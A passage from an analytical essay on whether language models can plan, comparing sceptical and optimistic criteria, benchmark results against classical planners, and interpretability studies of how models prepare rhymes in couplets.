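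This division of credit doesn't reduce the credit due to the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, since VAL only checked their finished plans. The division is harder to apply to training. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes training with answer-checking programs as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". If the checker used in training got the credit for everything the model did afterwards, a model could never earn credit for a skill it learned from marked answers, and neither could most students. The same article cites, with apparent approval, a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence is moving the "test" part of generate-and-test into the "generate" part. By that standard, learning to make better guesses is an intellectual achievement.

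Kambhampati writes that a shortcut is not reasoning "unless you have an ability to establish from first principles" that it gives the right answer. A model could therefore qualify without a checker if it reliably verified its own guesses. His group found that GPT-4 could not do this. When it checked its own solutions to map-colouring puzzles, the results got worse because it rejected correct solutions. So when Kambhampati demands a guarantee, he is partly demanding that the model be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

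### Does he mean the ordinary sense of the word?

Kambhampati kept the phrase "as it is normally understood", from his 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, almost unchanged in the 2024 version. He doesn't explain in either version whose understanding he means, but he seems to mean a specialist's, since he takes his tests from the International Planning Competition and expects plans to be ready to carry out. In 2023 he asked whether models can "actually do reasoning", and in 2024 he narrowed the question to whether they can "actually do principled reasoning".

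His treatment of "wedding plans" also fits poorly with everyday usage. He sets them aside as too abstract to carry out, but a couple with a date, a venue and a to-do list would normally say they have a wedding plan. In his talk he contrasts specialist planning with planning "as used in common parlance", which includes coming up with suitable actions and recipes. Classical planners must be given these, but he thinks language models are rather good at producing them. So by his own account, language models do part of what people ordinarily call planning.

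Everyday usage gives him some support. Someone who copies a friend's wedding plan has a plan but hasn't done much planning, so people seem to care how a plan came about. But he offers no evidence about how people use the word, and the phrase is better read as shorthand for the two-part account he gives in the same essay.

### Four programs that output the same plan

Suppose four programs receive the three-block task from the first section, and each prints the same correct plan: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, put B on C. The first is a lookup table, which finds the task in a long list and prints the plan stored beside it. The second always puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. The third searches forward from the starting state, like the classical planner in the first section.

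The fourth program chooses the last step first. Putting B on C would achieve the goal, but the hand must be holding B, so the program adds "pick up B" before it. That requires B to be clear and the hand to be empty, so it adds the two steps that move A. It also checks that no step undoes what another step needs, and it tries something else if it can't continue.

| Criterion | Lookup table | Fixed recipe | Forward search | Working back |
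|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces a valid plan here | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is reliable across domains | No | No, only with blocks | Yes, given enough time and memory | Yes, given enough time and memory |
| Succeeds on renamed tasks | No | Only if it can recognise the blocks by their structure | Yes | Yes |
| Works the plan out | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantees correctness without an outside checker | No, someone has to check the entries | Yes, with blocks | Yes | Yes |
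| Lets a later step shape earlier ones | No | Only while rebuilding | Yes | Yes |

Two changes illustrate the last row. If the last step stored in the lookup table is changed, the earlier steps stay the same. If the goal becomes having C on A, both the search program and the program that works back print "pick up C, put C on A". The recipe program still starts by taking A off B, which is now unnecessary, so it takes four steps.

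The search program and the program that works back meet all six criteria, while the lookup table meets only the first. Sceptics and optimists should easily agree about these three cases. Corrêa and colleagues would have had no reason to generate new tasks if a lookup table were enough for them. So planning-1 from the previous section, producing valid plans by any means, is too crude to describe what these optimists are looking for.

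The parties are likely to disagree about the recipe program. It solves every solvable block task without a checker, but it never compares two possible actions. Kambhampati classes general recipes as planning knowledge. This one also avoids the hard part of assembly, because clearing the table first prevents the steps from interfering with each other. Kambhampati might well say that the person who invented the recipe did the planning.

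Something like this program may already exist inside the newest models. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that the model often solves block tasks by unstacking everything and rebuilding. Even after they replaced every name with a random string, it often recognised the block domain and three of the other seven domains. People who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether the model plans when it stacks blocks, but their disagreement would be largely about the word "plan".

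### Have the sceptics raised the bar?

An optimist can fairly argue that the skeptics have changed their criteria as models improved. Kambhampati's group began in 2022 by counting valid plans on ordinary tasks. When GPT-4 reached about 30% on block problems in 2023, they turned to versions with the names changed. In September 2024, o1 solved 97.8% of the group's standard block problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues responded with larger problems, impossible problems and new random names. They also wrote that evaluations must now take "efficiency, cost, and guarantees" into account, while admitting that their original benchmark had ignored efficiency.

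They have good answers to most of this. They say they always intended the benchmark, PlanBench, to be a growing collection of tests, of which the standard block problems were only one. They introduced renaming when the best model was still failing about two thirds of the ordinary problems, so the verdict would have been negative without it. Efficiency hardly mattered before o1, because a model's running time depended only on the length of its answer. They also raise cost as a reason to hesitate before using o1, not as evidence that it can't plan.

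They also changed their verdict. They had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner". They would have had no reason to do this if they were simply protecting a conclusion.

Kambhampati has since partly returned to his earlier view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, from July 2026, reports his working hypothesis that reasoning models also perform approximate retrieval. He now places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, whereas his earlier essays treated it as an alternative to reasoning.

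Some of the change is a reasonable response to new information. In 2024 his group could only guess how o1 worked, and suspected that it used a special procedure while answering. By 2025 DeepSeek had published its R1 model, and the group could see that R1 was an ordinary language model with extra training. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether such models go beyond retrieval. But the meaning of "approximate retrieval" also seems to have shifted, and the less it contrasts with reasoning, the less clear it is why a system that does it can't be planning.

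In a November 2026 study, Zhu responded to recent progress on renamed tasks by making the names more confusing. This makes the test harder but keeps the same criterion for planning, since sceptics have always argued that names make no difference to a classical planner. Zhu found that models reasoned much worse under these names, even where they showed some understanding of the task. These failures are harder to interpret, though, because the model has to make sense of the strange names as well as plan.

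### Have the optimists lowered it?

Kambhampati made this charge in 2023 against papers that claimed language models could plan. He said many of them accepted vague recipes as plans, chose tasks whose steps could not interfere with one another, or relied on a person to fix the mistakes. His group showed how much such leniency can matter by ignoring some of the rules when marking GPT-4's plans. If the requirements for each action are ignored, for example, "pick up B, put B on C" counts as a valid plan. GPT-4's scores rose, but about a quarter of its plans still missed the goal under the most lenient marking.

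The charge doesn't apply to Corrêa and colleagues. Their block tasks involve up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's standard set has at most five blocks and 16 steps. They acknowledge that their approach offers no guarantees and that its plans may not be the shortest, but the sceptics' early scores required neither.

This objection has more force against people who find planning in hidden activations. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained, in a passage that Quanta reprints, about programmers who name part of a program something like "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. A researcher who labels some activations a "planned word" should likewise be able to convince others that the model is planning without using that label.

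The best defence of this criterion is that language models often fail it. Gemma-2-2B failed it on a poem, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even large models seldom plan far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. This suggests that the criterion wasn't chosen to make language models look good. McDermott's advice also applies to "approximate retrieval", since a process given that name could still involve search.

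Optimists don't always stick to one criterion either. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that discussing what reasoning models can do is more productive than dwelling on why they can do it. In the same article he said OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", which is a claim about how it gets its answers.

### How far the first premise holds

Kambhampati and the Anthropic researchers who studied rhyme clearly use different criteria for planning. Kambhampati requires a model to assemble a plan that someone could carry out, with steps that don't interfere with each other. The Anthropic researchers look for a word that the model chooses in advance and that influences the words leading up to it. A model could meet either criterion without meeting the other.

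The dispute between Zhu and Corrêa and colleagues is hardly verbal, because both treat success on renamed tasks as the mark of pure planning. They disagree about how well current models do on those tasks, and perhaps about how well a model must do to qualify.

The disagreement between Kambhampati and Corrêa and colleagues is harder to classify. Both sides use the early tests, and Kambhampati asks for more. But some of what he asks for is evidence of planning rather than part of what the word means. He introduced renamed tasks to find out whether GPT-4 was retrieving its plans, and Corrêa and colleagues use them for much the same purpose. The two sides could mean the same thing by "planning" and disagree about how much a good score proves.

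Knowing what "plan" means is also not enough to tell whether a model meets the requirement that a plan not be retrieved. Someone who says "It doesn't plan, because it only retrieves" is expressing a view about the word and making a claim about the model, and an optimist can accept the first and deny the second. Corrêa and colleagues come close to doing this when they argue that recognising familiar domains can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on renamed tasks. On this point, the two sides seem to disagree more about the model than about the word.

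## What the models have been observed to do

A dispute about a model is merely verbal only if both sides agree on what researchers have observed it to do. In planning tasks, a program checks each plan, so researchers who run the same model on the same tasks should get about the same number of correct plans, whatever they take planning to be. Yet in January 2026 one group reported that reasoning models could not reliably push a single box along a corridor for more than about 25 moves, and by May another reported that a language model had solved more planning tasks than any of three classical planners.

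### GPT-4 and o1-preview on PlanBench

From 2022 to 2024, Kambhampati's group gave each new model the same 600 small block-stacking tasks from PlanBench. GPT-4 solved 210 of them. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376, the most of the ten ordinary language models in the group's September 2024 comparison. When the tasks used the "attack" and "feast" vocabulary, GPT-4 solved one, or 26 if the prompt included a worked example, and no ordinary model reached 5%.

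Valmeekam and colleagues also told GPT-4 which ordinary term each strange one stood for. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have returned to its usual score of about a third, but GPT-4 scored 10%. This is harder to excuse than the original drop, because the model no longer had to guess what the terms meant.

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than earlier models. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary tasks, 317 of the renamed ones and 224 of those that used random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero. It solved fewer than a quarter of 110 larger tasks, which had six to 20 blocks and required plans of at least 20 steps. Another test used 100 of the small tasks, altered so that no plan could succeed. The model identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, solved all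 600 ordinary tasks in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

The group concluded that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". This conclusion was about the ordinary models, and the group left open whether o1 could plan. Optimists have not contested the figures. Corrêa and colleagues cite them as the baseline from which later models improved, and they also used the group's method of renaming.

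### Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and the classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues used 360 tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. For each task, they gave the model a formal description of the domain and task, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of requirements. The model had one attempt and no tools.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of the three planners solved 234. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini solved 231 and the planner still solved 234. GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152. The table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, a well-established classical planner, in each domain.

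| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 34 | 14 | 10 |
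| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA overall. It solved 50 more across Childsnack and Spanner but 49 fewer across the other domains, so a different choice of domains could have produced a different winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner may also depend on the choice of domains, since planners stayed ahead of it in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. The results support the claim that the best models now rival classical planners on tasks of this kind, but they don't show that the models have overtaken them.

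GPT-5 solved fewer tasks in every domain after renaming. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more renamed tasks than ordinary ones in four domains, including 28 block tasks instead of 21. Some of this may be luck, since there was only one attempt at each task, but it is still a reason not to treat the size of a drop as a direct measure of how far a model depends on familiar names. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning traces for the renamed tasks it solved, which suggests that a task can take more reasoning without familiar names even when the model still solves it.

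Renaming did not fully disguise the tasks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Those four domains contain only 180 tasks, so even if the model solved all of them, at least 51 of its 231 successes came from the other four. Recognising a domain doesn't supply a plan for a newly generated task, but it might help the model recall a method, so it remains unclear how much the successes depended on recall.

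The planner LAMA was limited to 30 minutes per task on one processor core, with eight gibibytes of memory. DeepSeek's R1, the only model in the study whose hardware needs outsiders can estimate, requires more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues describe language models as "orders of magnitude less efficient" than planners. The models also lack LAMA's guarantee that any plan it returns is valid.

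### How short are the plans?

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) that scores like these "prove that LLMs can plan". They then asked whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan, not just a valid one.

In most of their block tasks, each tower contains at most one block named in the goal, and the lowest block of the goal tower is already on the table, so the length of the shortest plan is easy to calculate. Each block on top of a goal block takes two steps, one to lift it off and one to put it down. Each goal block except the lowest takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In the three-block task from the first section, moving A takes two steps and putting B on C takes two, which gives the four-step plan.

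LAMA began to fail or produce inefficient plans at about 25 wanted blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some tasks with more than 100. Gemini also solved large tasks in a version disguised as a graph-rewriting puzzle, although it failed intermittently from about 90 wanted blocks and consistently after 150. LAMA had only 60 seconds per task in these tests, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

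Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks in the main series and found a shortest plan in only 21%, although the abstract says that the models follow the theoretical limit "with near-perfect precision". Short plans are also weak evidence of search on these tasks, because a slightly modified version of the recipe program from the previous section, one that clears only the blocks in its way, would find a shortest plan every time without comparing any alternatives. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many tasks as before, but its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. They suspect that it was falling back on a cruder method.

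### One box in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on a very simple version of Sokoban. The player stands at one end of a corridor, the goal is at the other end, and a single box is between them. The player only has to walk up to the box and push it to the goal. The corridors ranged from five to 100 squares long.

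Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and it was close to zero in the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues took this to suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", but their own analysis points to the models simply miscounting the squares. Even a small chance of error at each square adds up, so a model that goes wrong at 2% of squares would get through 25 of them about 60% of the time and through 100 only about 13%. In the longer corridors, the models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the token limit.

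A second experiment supports the mundane explanation. Monti and colleagues let GPT-5-mini describe the puzzle in formal notation and pass it to a classical planner, which did all the planning. Results improved only modestly, because the model could not read the map reliably. It often described the corridor incorrectly, particularly when the corridor ran vertically, and the planner then solved the wrong puzzle. Most of the trouble remained even though the model was no longer doing the planning, so it is hard to blame it on an inability to plan ahead.

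### Why both results can be true

The strongest model in the corridor study was much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this can't be the whole explanation, since both groups tested DeepSeek R1. R1 solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, including ten of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, which contain up to 78 boxes.

How the researchers wrote the tasks probably matters more. The corridor puzzles were drawings made of typed characters, so a model had to count a row of identical symbols to find a corridor's length. Corrêa and colleagues used a formal notation that names each square and lists which squares are next to each other, so a model can work from one square to the next without counting.

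Monti and colleagues also limited each answer to 32,768 tokens, including the reasoning trace, and left the OpenAI models at a medium level of reasoning effort. Corrêa and colleagues set no limit beyond the providers' own. The corridor study accepted only the exact shortest sequence of moves, whereas VAL accepts any valid plan, though a corridor offers little opportunity for unnecessary moves in a valid plan.

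The two studies also measured different things about length, so a sceptic and an optimist could accept both sets of figures. Corrêa and colleagues found that models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, so there is no general barrier at 25. This doesn't show that the same models would succeed reliably at 25 steps, because a model can solve one very large task with a repetitive structure and fail several smaller ones. The corridor study measured reliability, but on a task where the models had a particular weakness.

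### Results from autumn 2026

The newest models have solved sliding puzzles that need more than 25 moves without using tools. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models in October on a four-by-four version of the 8-puzzle, with some squares blocked on many of the boards. Each model had to give all its moves in one response, with no feedback. The shortest solution to each board was between ten and 60 moves long. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved all 400 boards on all three attempts. Ling's 2025 study with Schepanowski, on the original 8-puzzle, had reported invalid moves and plans that ended before reaching the goal.

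Smaller models still made such mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 56% of the plans on boards needing up to 40 moves and about 12% on those needing 50 or 60. The three strongest models wasted moves instead. The prompt asked for a shortest solution, and Astra found one on 27% of its attempts at the boards with shorter solutions. On the boards with the longest solutions, it used about 126 moves on average where 55 would have been enough. The boards were also fairly easy, since each has a solution in which every move takes a tile closer to its place. On harder boards, a player must sometimes move a tile away from its place before bringing it back.

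Cheng and Ling present their results as evidence of "long-horizon limitations in unaided planning", even though three of the models never failed. Corrêa and colleagues would have given those three full marks. The two groups could agree on every move the models made and still differ over whether a good planner has to be efficient, so that part of their disagreement looks verbal.

Models still have plenty of room for improvement on other recent tests. *MindTopo* (September 2026) covers tasks about spatial properties such as enclosure, order and knots. GPT-6 Astra solved about half of the planning tasks overall. It solved 82% of the easy ones, where people solved almost 100%, and 18% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2% on the same planning tasks, a few months after it had outscored classical planners on Corrêa and colleagues' set. Zhu's November results, on tasks with deliberately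 confusing names, also show room for improvement.

An optimist who generalises from block stacking to all planning would be making a factual mistake, one that doesn't depend on what "planning" means. So would a sceptic who still relied on the o1-preview results.

### Whose verdict changed

The dispute could have been only about the word "plan", even though new results changed people's minds. A test result can't change what a word means, but it can change whether someone applies the word. Suppose two people agree that a boy is 185 centimetres tall. One calls him tall, and the other keeps that word for people over 190, so their dispute is verbal. Two years later he measures 195, and now both call him tall, although they never disagreed about his height.

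The same thing could happen with language models. Someone who says a model plans only if it succeeds on renamed tasks could have refused to say that GPT-4 plans and then agreed that Gemini 3.1 Pro does, while disagreeing with an optimist only about the meaning of "plan". Strictly speaking, this person hasn't changed their mind, since the two verdicts are about different models.

Someone who changes their verdict on whether models plan has a criterion that responds to evidence. They are not the kind of sceptic Hirsch's test was meant to catch, who would deny that models plan no matter what the models did. If the results also surprised people, they had probably made different predictions, and a disagreement about predictions is a disagreement about the models. There was some disagreement of this kind at the beginning, when Kambhampati's group tested GPT-3 and contradicted the claims then being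 made for it. A checker could settle what the two sides disagreed about then, so the premise that they agreed on the observed behaviour was false at that point.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp provide the clearest example of researchers changing their conclusion in response to new evidence. In the first version of their study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in November 2025, GPT-5 already matched LAMA on ordinary tasks. But they said they were not suggesting that language models could replace planners, and they described the results on renamed tasks as "hinting at" better symbolic reasoning. By May 2026 they had added newer models and concluded that language models "might finally be able to plan". They had not changed their domains or their definition of a valid plan.

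Other planning researchers saw the same results and kept their position. In *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), Katz, Kokel and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 can approach LAMA's score. They still recommend a future in which language models "are not planners themselves" but write the code for planners, which people can then test and run cheaply. They object that a model solving tasks directly offers no guarantees, is expensive, and starts from scratch on each new task.

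"Not planners themselves" is mostly advice about engineering, though out of context it sounds like a flat contradiction of Corrêa and colleagues. A higher score wouldn't rebut that advice unless the cost also fell and some guarantee came with it. The two groups hardly disagree about the advice. Katz and colleagues illustrate the approach they favour with other work by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in which language models write the estimates that guide a classical planner's search.

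Kambhampati's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to the May 2026 results, and its recent writing focuses less on scores. In the version of their position paper published at a 2026 machine learning conference, Kambhampati and colleagues credit models that write long traces with leading "recent advances in general planning and problem solving". They consider it "beyond dispute" that writing such traces seems to improve performance, but they deny that the traces show users how a model reached its answer. Kambhampati discussed the same theme in July in *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, an invited talk at a workshop on planning and language models.

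### What a sceptic can accept

A sceptic can accept every figure that Corrêa and colleagues report and still stand by the verdict on GPT-4. Someone who objects to the lack of guarantees or to the cost can also accept the figures, since Corrêa and colleagues make both points themselves. Someone who thinks the models apply remembered methods instead of searching can accept them as well, because you can't tell from a count of valid plans how a model found them.

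Two sceptical claims are harder to maintain together. Kambhampati's group held in 2024 that approximate retrieval alone was not enough, but his working hypothesis in 2026 was that reasoning models also perform approximate retrieval. If both claims are true, the newest models' success must be less general or less robust than it looks. Zhu's results with confusing names and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on *MindTopo* give him some support. But across eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes when random strings replaced the names. If similar results hold in more domains and under harsher renaming, he will have to give up one of the claims or stretch the meaning of "approximate retrieval" still further.

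## A test case: planning a rhyme

Researchers have to examine a model's hidden activations to find out how it arrives at its output, and rhyming couplets have become a popular task for this. If the first line ends in "light", the model should end the second line on the same sound, so researchers know in advance roughly which words it might use and where the rhyme will come.

Most researchers who study couplets think some language models plan, but they seem to contradict one another about which models do. This makes couplets a good case for trying Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word.

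### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of its own line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the end of the line. A feature, in this research, is a pattern in the hidden activations that usually appears when the text involves one particular thing. A second program is trained to identify these patterns.

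A feature can be present without affecting the output, so the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model write the line again. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, had disappeared along with "rabbit". In another test, they added features for "green" or "rabbit" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they steered at each position in the carrot couplet in turn, only steering at the line break affected the rhyme.

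They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always work this way. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the tools are private. Other researchers therefore turned to open models, whose activations anyone can record.

### Probing, steering and patching

These researchers use three main methods. One is probing, in which they record a model's activations at one position in many texts and train a small program, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the word that will end the next line. If the probe predicts that word well in new texts, the activations contain information about it.

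To steer a model, researchers add a fixed set of numbers to its activations at one position. One way to find these numbers is to average the activations for many lines that end in "-ight", do the same for lines that end in "-ing", and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the activations for a line that ends in "wing" should push the model towards an "-ight" rhyme.

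In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy its activations at one position in the second run, and insert them at the same position in the first. If the output then changes towards what the second prompt produces, something at that position influences the output.

Steering and patching can show that activations affect a model's output, but probing can't. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with an imaginary model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, though the model only ever has to compute the next number. If the activations represent the 4 the model has just written, the probe can learn to predict the 10 that comes three tokens later, even if nothing in the activations represents that 10.

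Hanna and Ameisen also found a case like this in real models. Dong and colleagues had asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and a probe could often predict the animal before the sentence began. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the probing and then patched in activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal also showed little sign of preparation. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

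A probe that fails is hard to interpret too. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) trained one to identify routes a model could have taken through a small symbolic world but did not choose. The probe succeeded on 2% of the test pairs, while a simple method that used only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the other routes, since a better probe might have found one.

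### Four definitions

Four groups have turned the rabbit example into a definition of planning. Nainani and colleagues did so in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025). Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into a forward and a backward part, as does *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that affects the output.

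| Source | What the model represents in advance | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature at an earlier position promotes a particular later token (future-token encoding) | Subtracting the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later token, and removes the later token (precursor influence) |
| Maar and colleagues | Representations at earlier positions encode properties of one or more later "goal tokens" (forward planning) | The model uses them to generate the tokens in between (backward planning). Planning is successful if the representations help cause the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal tokens more likely |
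| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a token or concept causes the model to output it more than one position after the end of the input (forward planning) | The same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses the token or concept (backward planning) |
| Ma and Rui | A probe can decode the rhyme word substantially better at one position than at others (planning-compatible representation) | Replacing the activations there with those from a run aimed at another rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme (causally active planning site) |

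A context "licenses" a word if it prepares for that word in particular, as "an" prepares for "accountant" and would be wrong before "biologist".

The rabbit couplet appears to satisfy all four definitions, although whether it satisfies the first depends on which word the model is choosing. With "rabbit" suppressed, the line still begins "His hunger was", so the couplet doesn't satisfy it when the model is choosing "His". It does when the model is choosing "like", because suppression changes that word and the words after it, and removes "rabbit".

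The definitions classify other cases differently. Hanna and Ameisen consider a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. They would call this forward planning only, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Ma and Rui's definition of a causally active planning site sets no condition on the words in between, so a similar result in a couplet would satisfy it.

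Nainani and colleagues require that subtracting the feature changes the words in between, but not that those words prepare for the later word. They also look for a particular token, whereas Maar and colleagues accept a property of it, such as its sound. A model that represents the "-ight" ending of its line, but not yet a specific word such as "night" or "light", could therefore meet Maar and colleagues' definition and fail Nainani and colleagues'.

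### The conflict without the word

Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the carrot line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), about half as many as Gemma-2-2B has. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets by Alibaba's Qwen3 models, even at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site at the line break in only one of the 14 models they tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B.

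To apply Chalmers's method, we have to ban "planning" and also "improvisation", which these papers use for its absence. For any given model, three claims can replace them:

1. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the later rhyme.
2. Changing the activations at the line break changes the later rhyme.
3. The words before the rhyme shift to suit it.

The table lists each group's findings, including those of Jacopin (2026), who tested in *Planning or Improvisation?* whether the Haiku result holds in four small open models.

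| Study | Models | 1. Last word | 2. Line break | 3. Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect from features for a word | Changes the rhyme | Shift to suit it in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, on one couplet | No effect from features for a word | No effect from features for a word | No shift |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Changes the rhyme in all | Marked effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Suit the rhyme more than chance would predict in all |
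| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Changes the rhyme, mainly in the 8B and 14B models | Not tested separately | Shift in the 8B and 14B models, but with no clear sign of suiting the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Changes the rhyme in nearly all | Changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | No effect from features for a word | No effect | Not measured |

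### The last word of the first line

Nearly everyone who changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line found that the later rhyme changed too. When Maar and colleagues steered models between ten groups of rhyming words, all but the models worst at rhyming switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The larger Qwen3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study switched about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. When Ma and Rui patched the last word in every layer at once, the switch rate was at least 37% in every Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model. It was 1% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 76% in the largest.

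Jacopin seems to have found the opposite. He tried intervening at every position in his prompts, and it had an effect only at the very end, next to where the rhyme word would appear. But he used features that promote a particular word, not a sound. When he added one at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the promoted word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme didn't change. An intervention that makes a model produce a word immediately can't show whether the model is holding a rhyme sound for later.

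The difference between a word and a sound also matters for Gemma-2-2B. Nainani and colleagues found that features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, but the model also used features for the sounds in the rhyme. Maar and colleagues would count an early representation of the sound as forward planning. They had much less success steering towards a single word, shifting the balance between "night" and "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Smaller models may therefore represent the sound early without having chosen the word.

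But agreement on this claim doesn't show much about preparation. Patching the last word in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ended in "fright" and they patched in the activations for "fear". The model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", as it might have if the line had ended in "fear". A model that retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only when it reached the end of its own line would respond in the same way.

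Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen3 does something like this. They identified features that activate near the end of a line of verse and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the previous line. When they strengthened these features early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

### The line break

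An effect at the line break is better evidence because both prompts have the same token there. If patching that token changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the first line's ending there and used it later.

Ma and Rui found this only in Gemma-3-27B. When they patched every layer at the line break, the model switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time. None of the other 13 models switched more than 7% of the time, including Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. A probe could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Llama and Qwen3 models, but, as with the animals in the stories, this information hardly affected the output.

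In Gemma-3-27B, they traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. About halfway through the model's layers, these heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break. This copying doesn't seem to be essential, though. When Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from drawing on the line break, the same model could still rhyme well by drawing on the last word. It failed only when they blocked both.

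Maar and colleagues also found a marked effect at the line break in Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models, so this doesn't conflict with their result. Both groups found the effect in Gemma-3-27B and little or none in the Qwen3 and Llama models. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching, but they saw the same pattern in a larger steering experiment.

Jacopin's last experiment extends the agreement to small models. He swapped all the activations at the line break for those from a poem with a different rhyme. The other rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four when he changed nothing. He calls his results "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right, since Haiku is probably far larger than anything he tested.

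Once we specify the model and the position, there is no disagreement about the line break. "Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site there" is compatible with "planning is universal" because the second claim is about whether the model prepares for a rhyme anywhere, not just at the line break.

### The words before the rhyme

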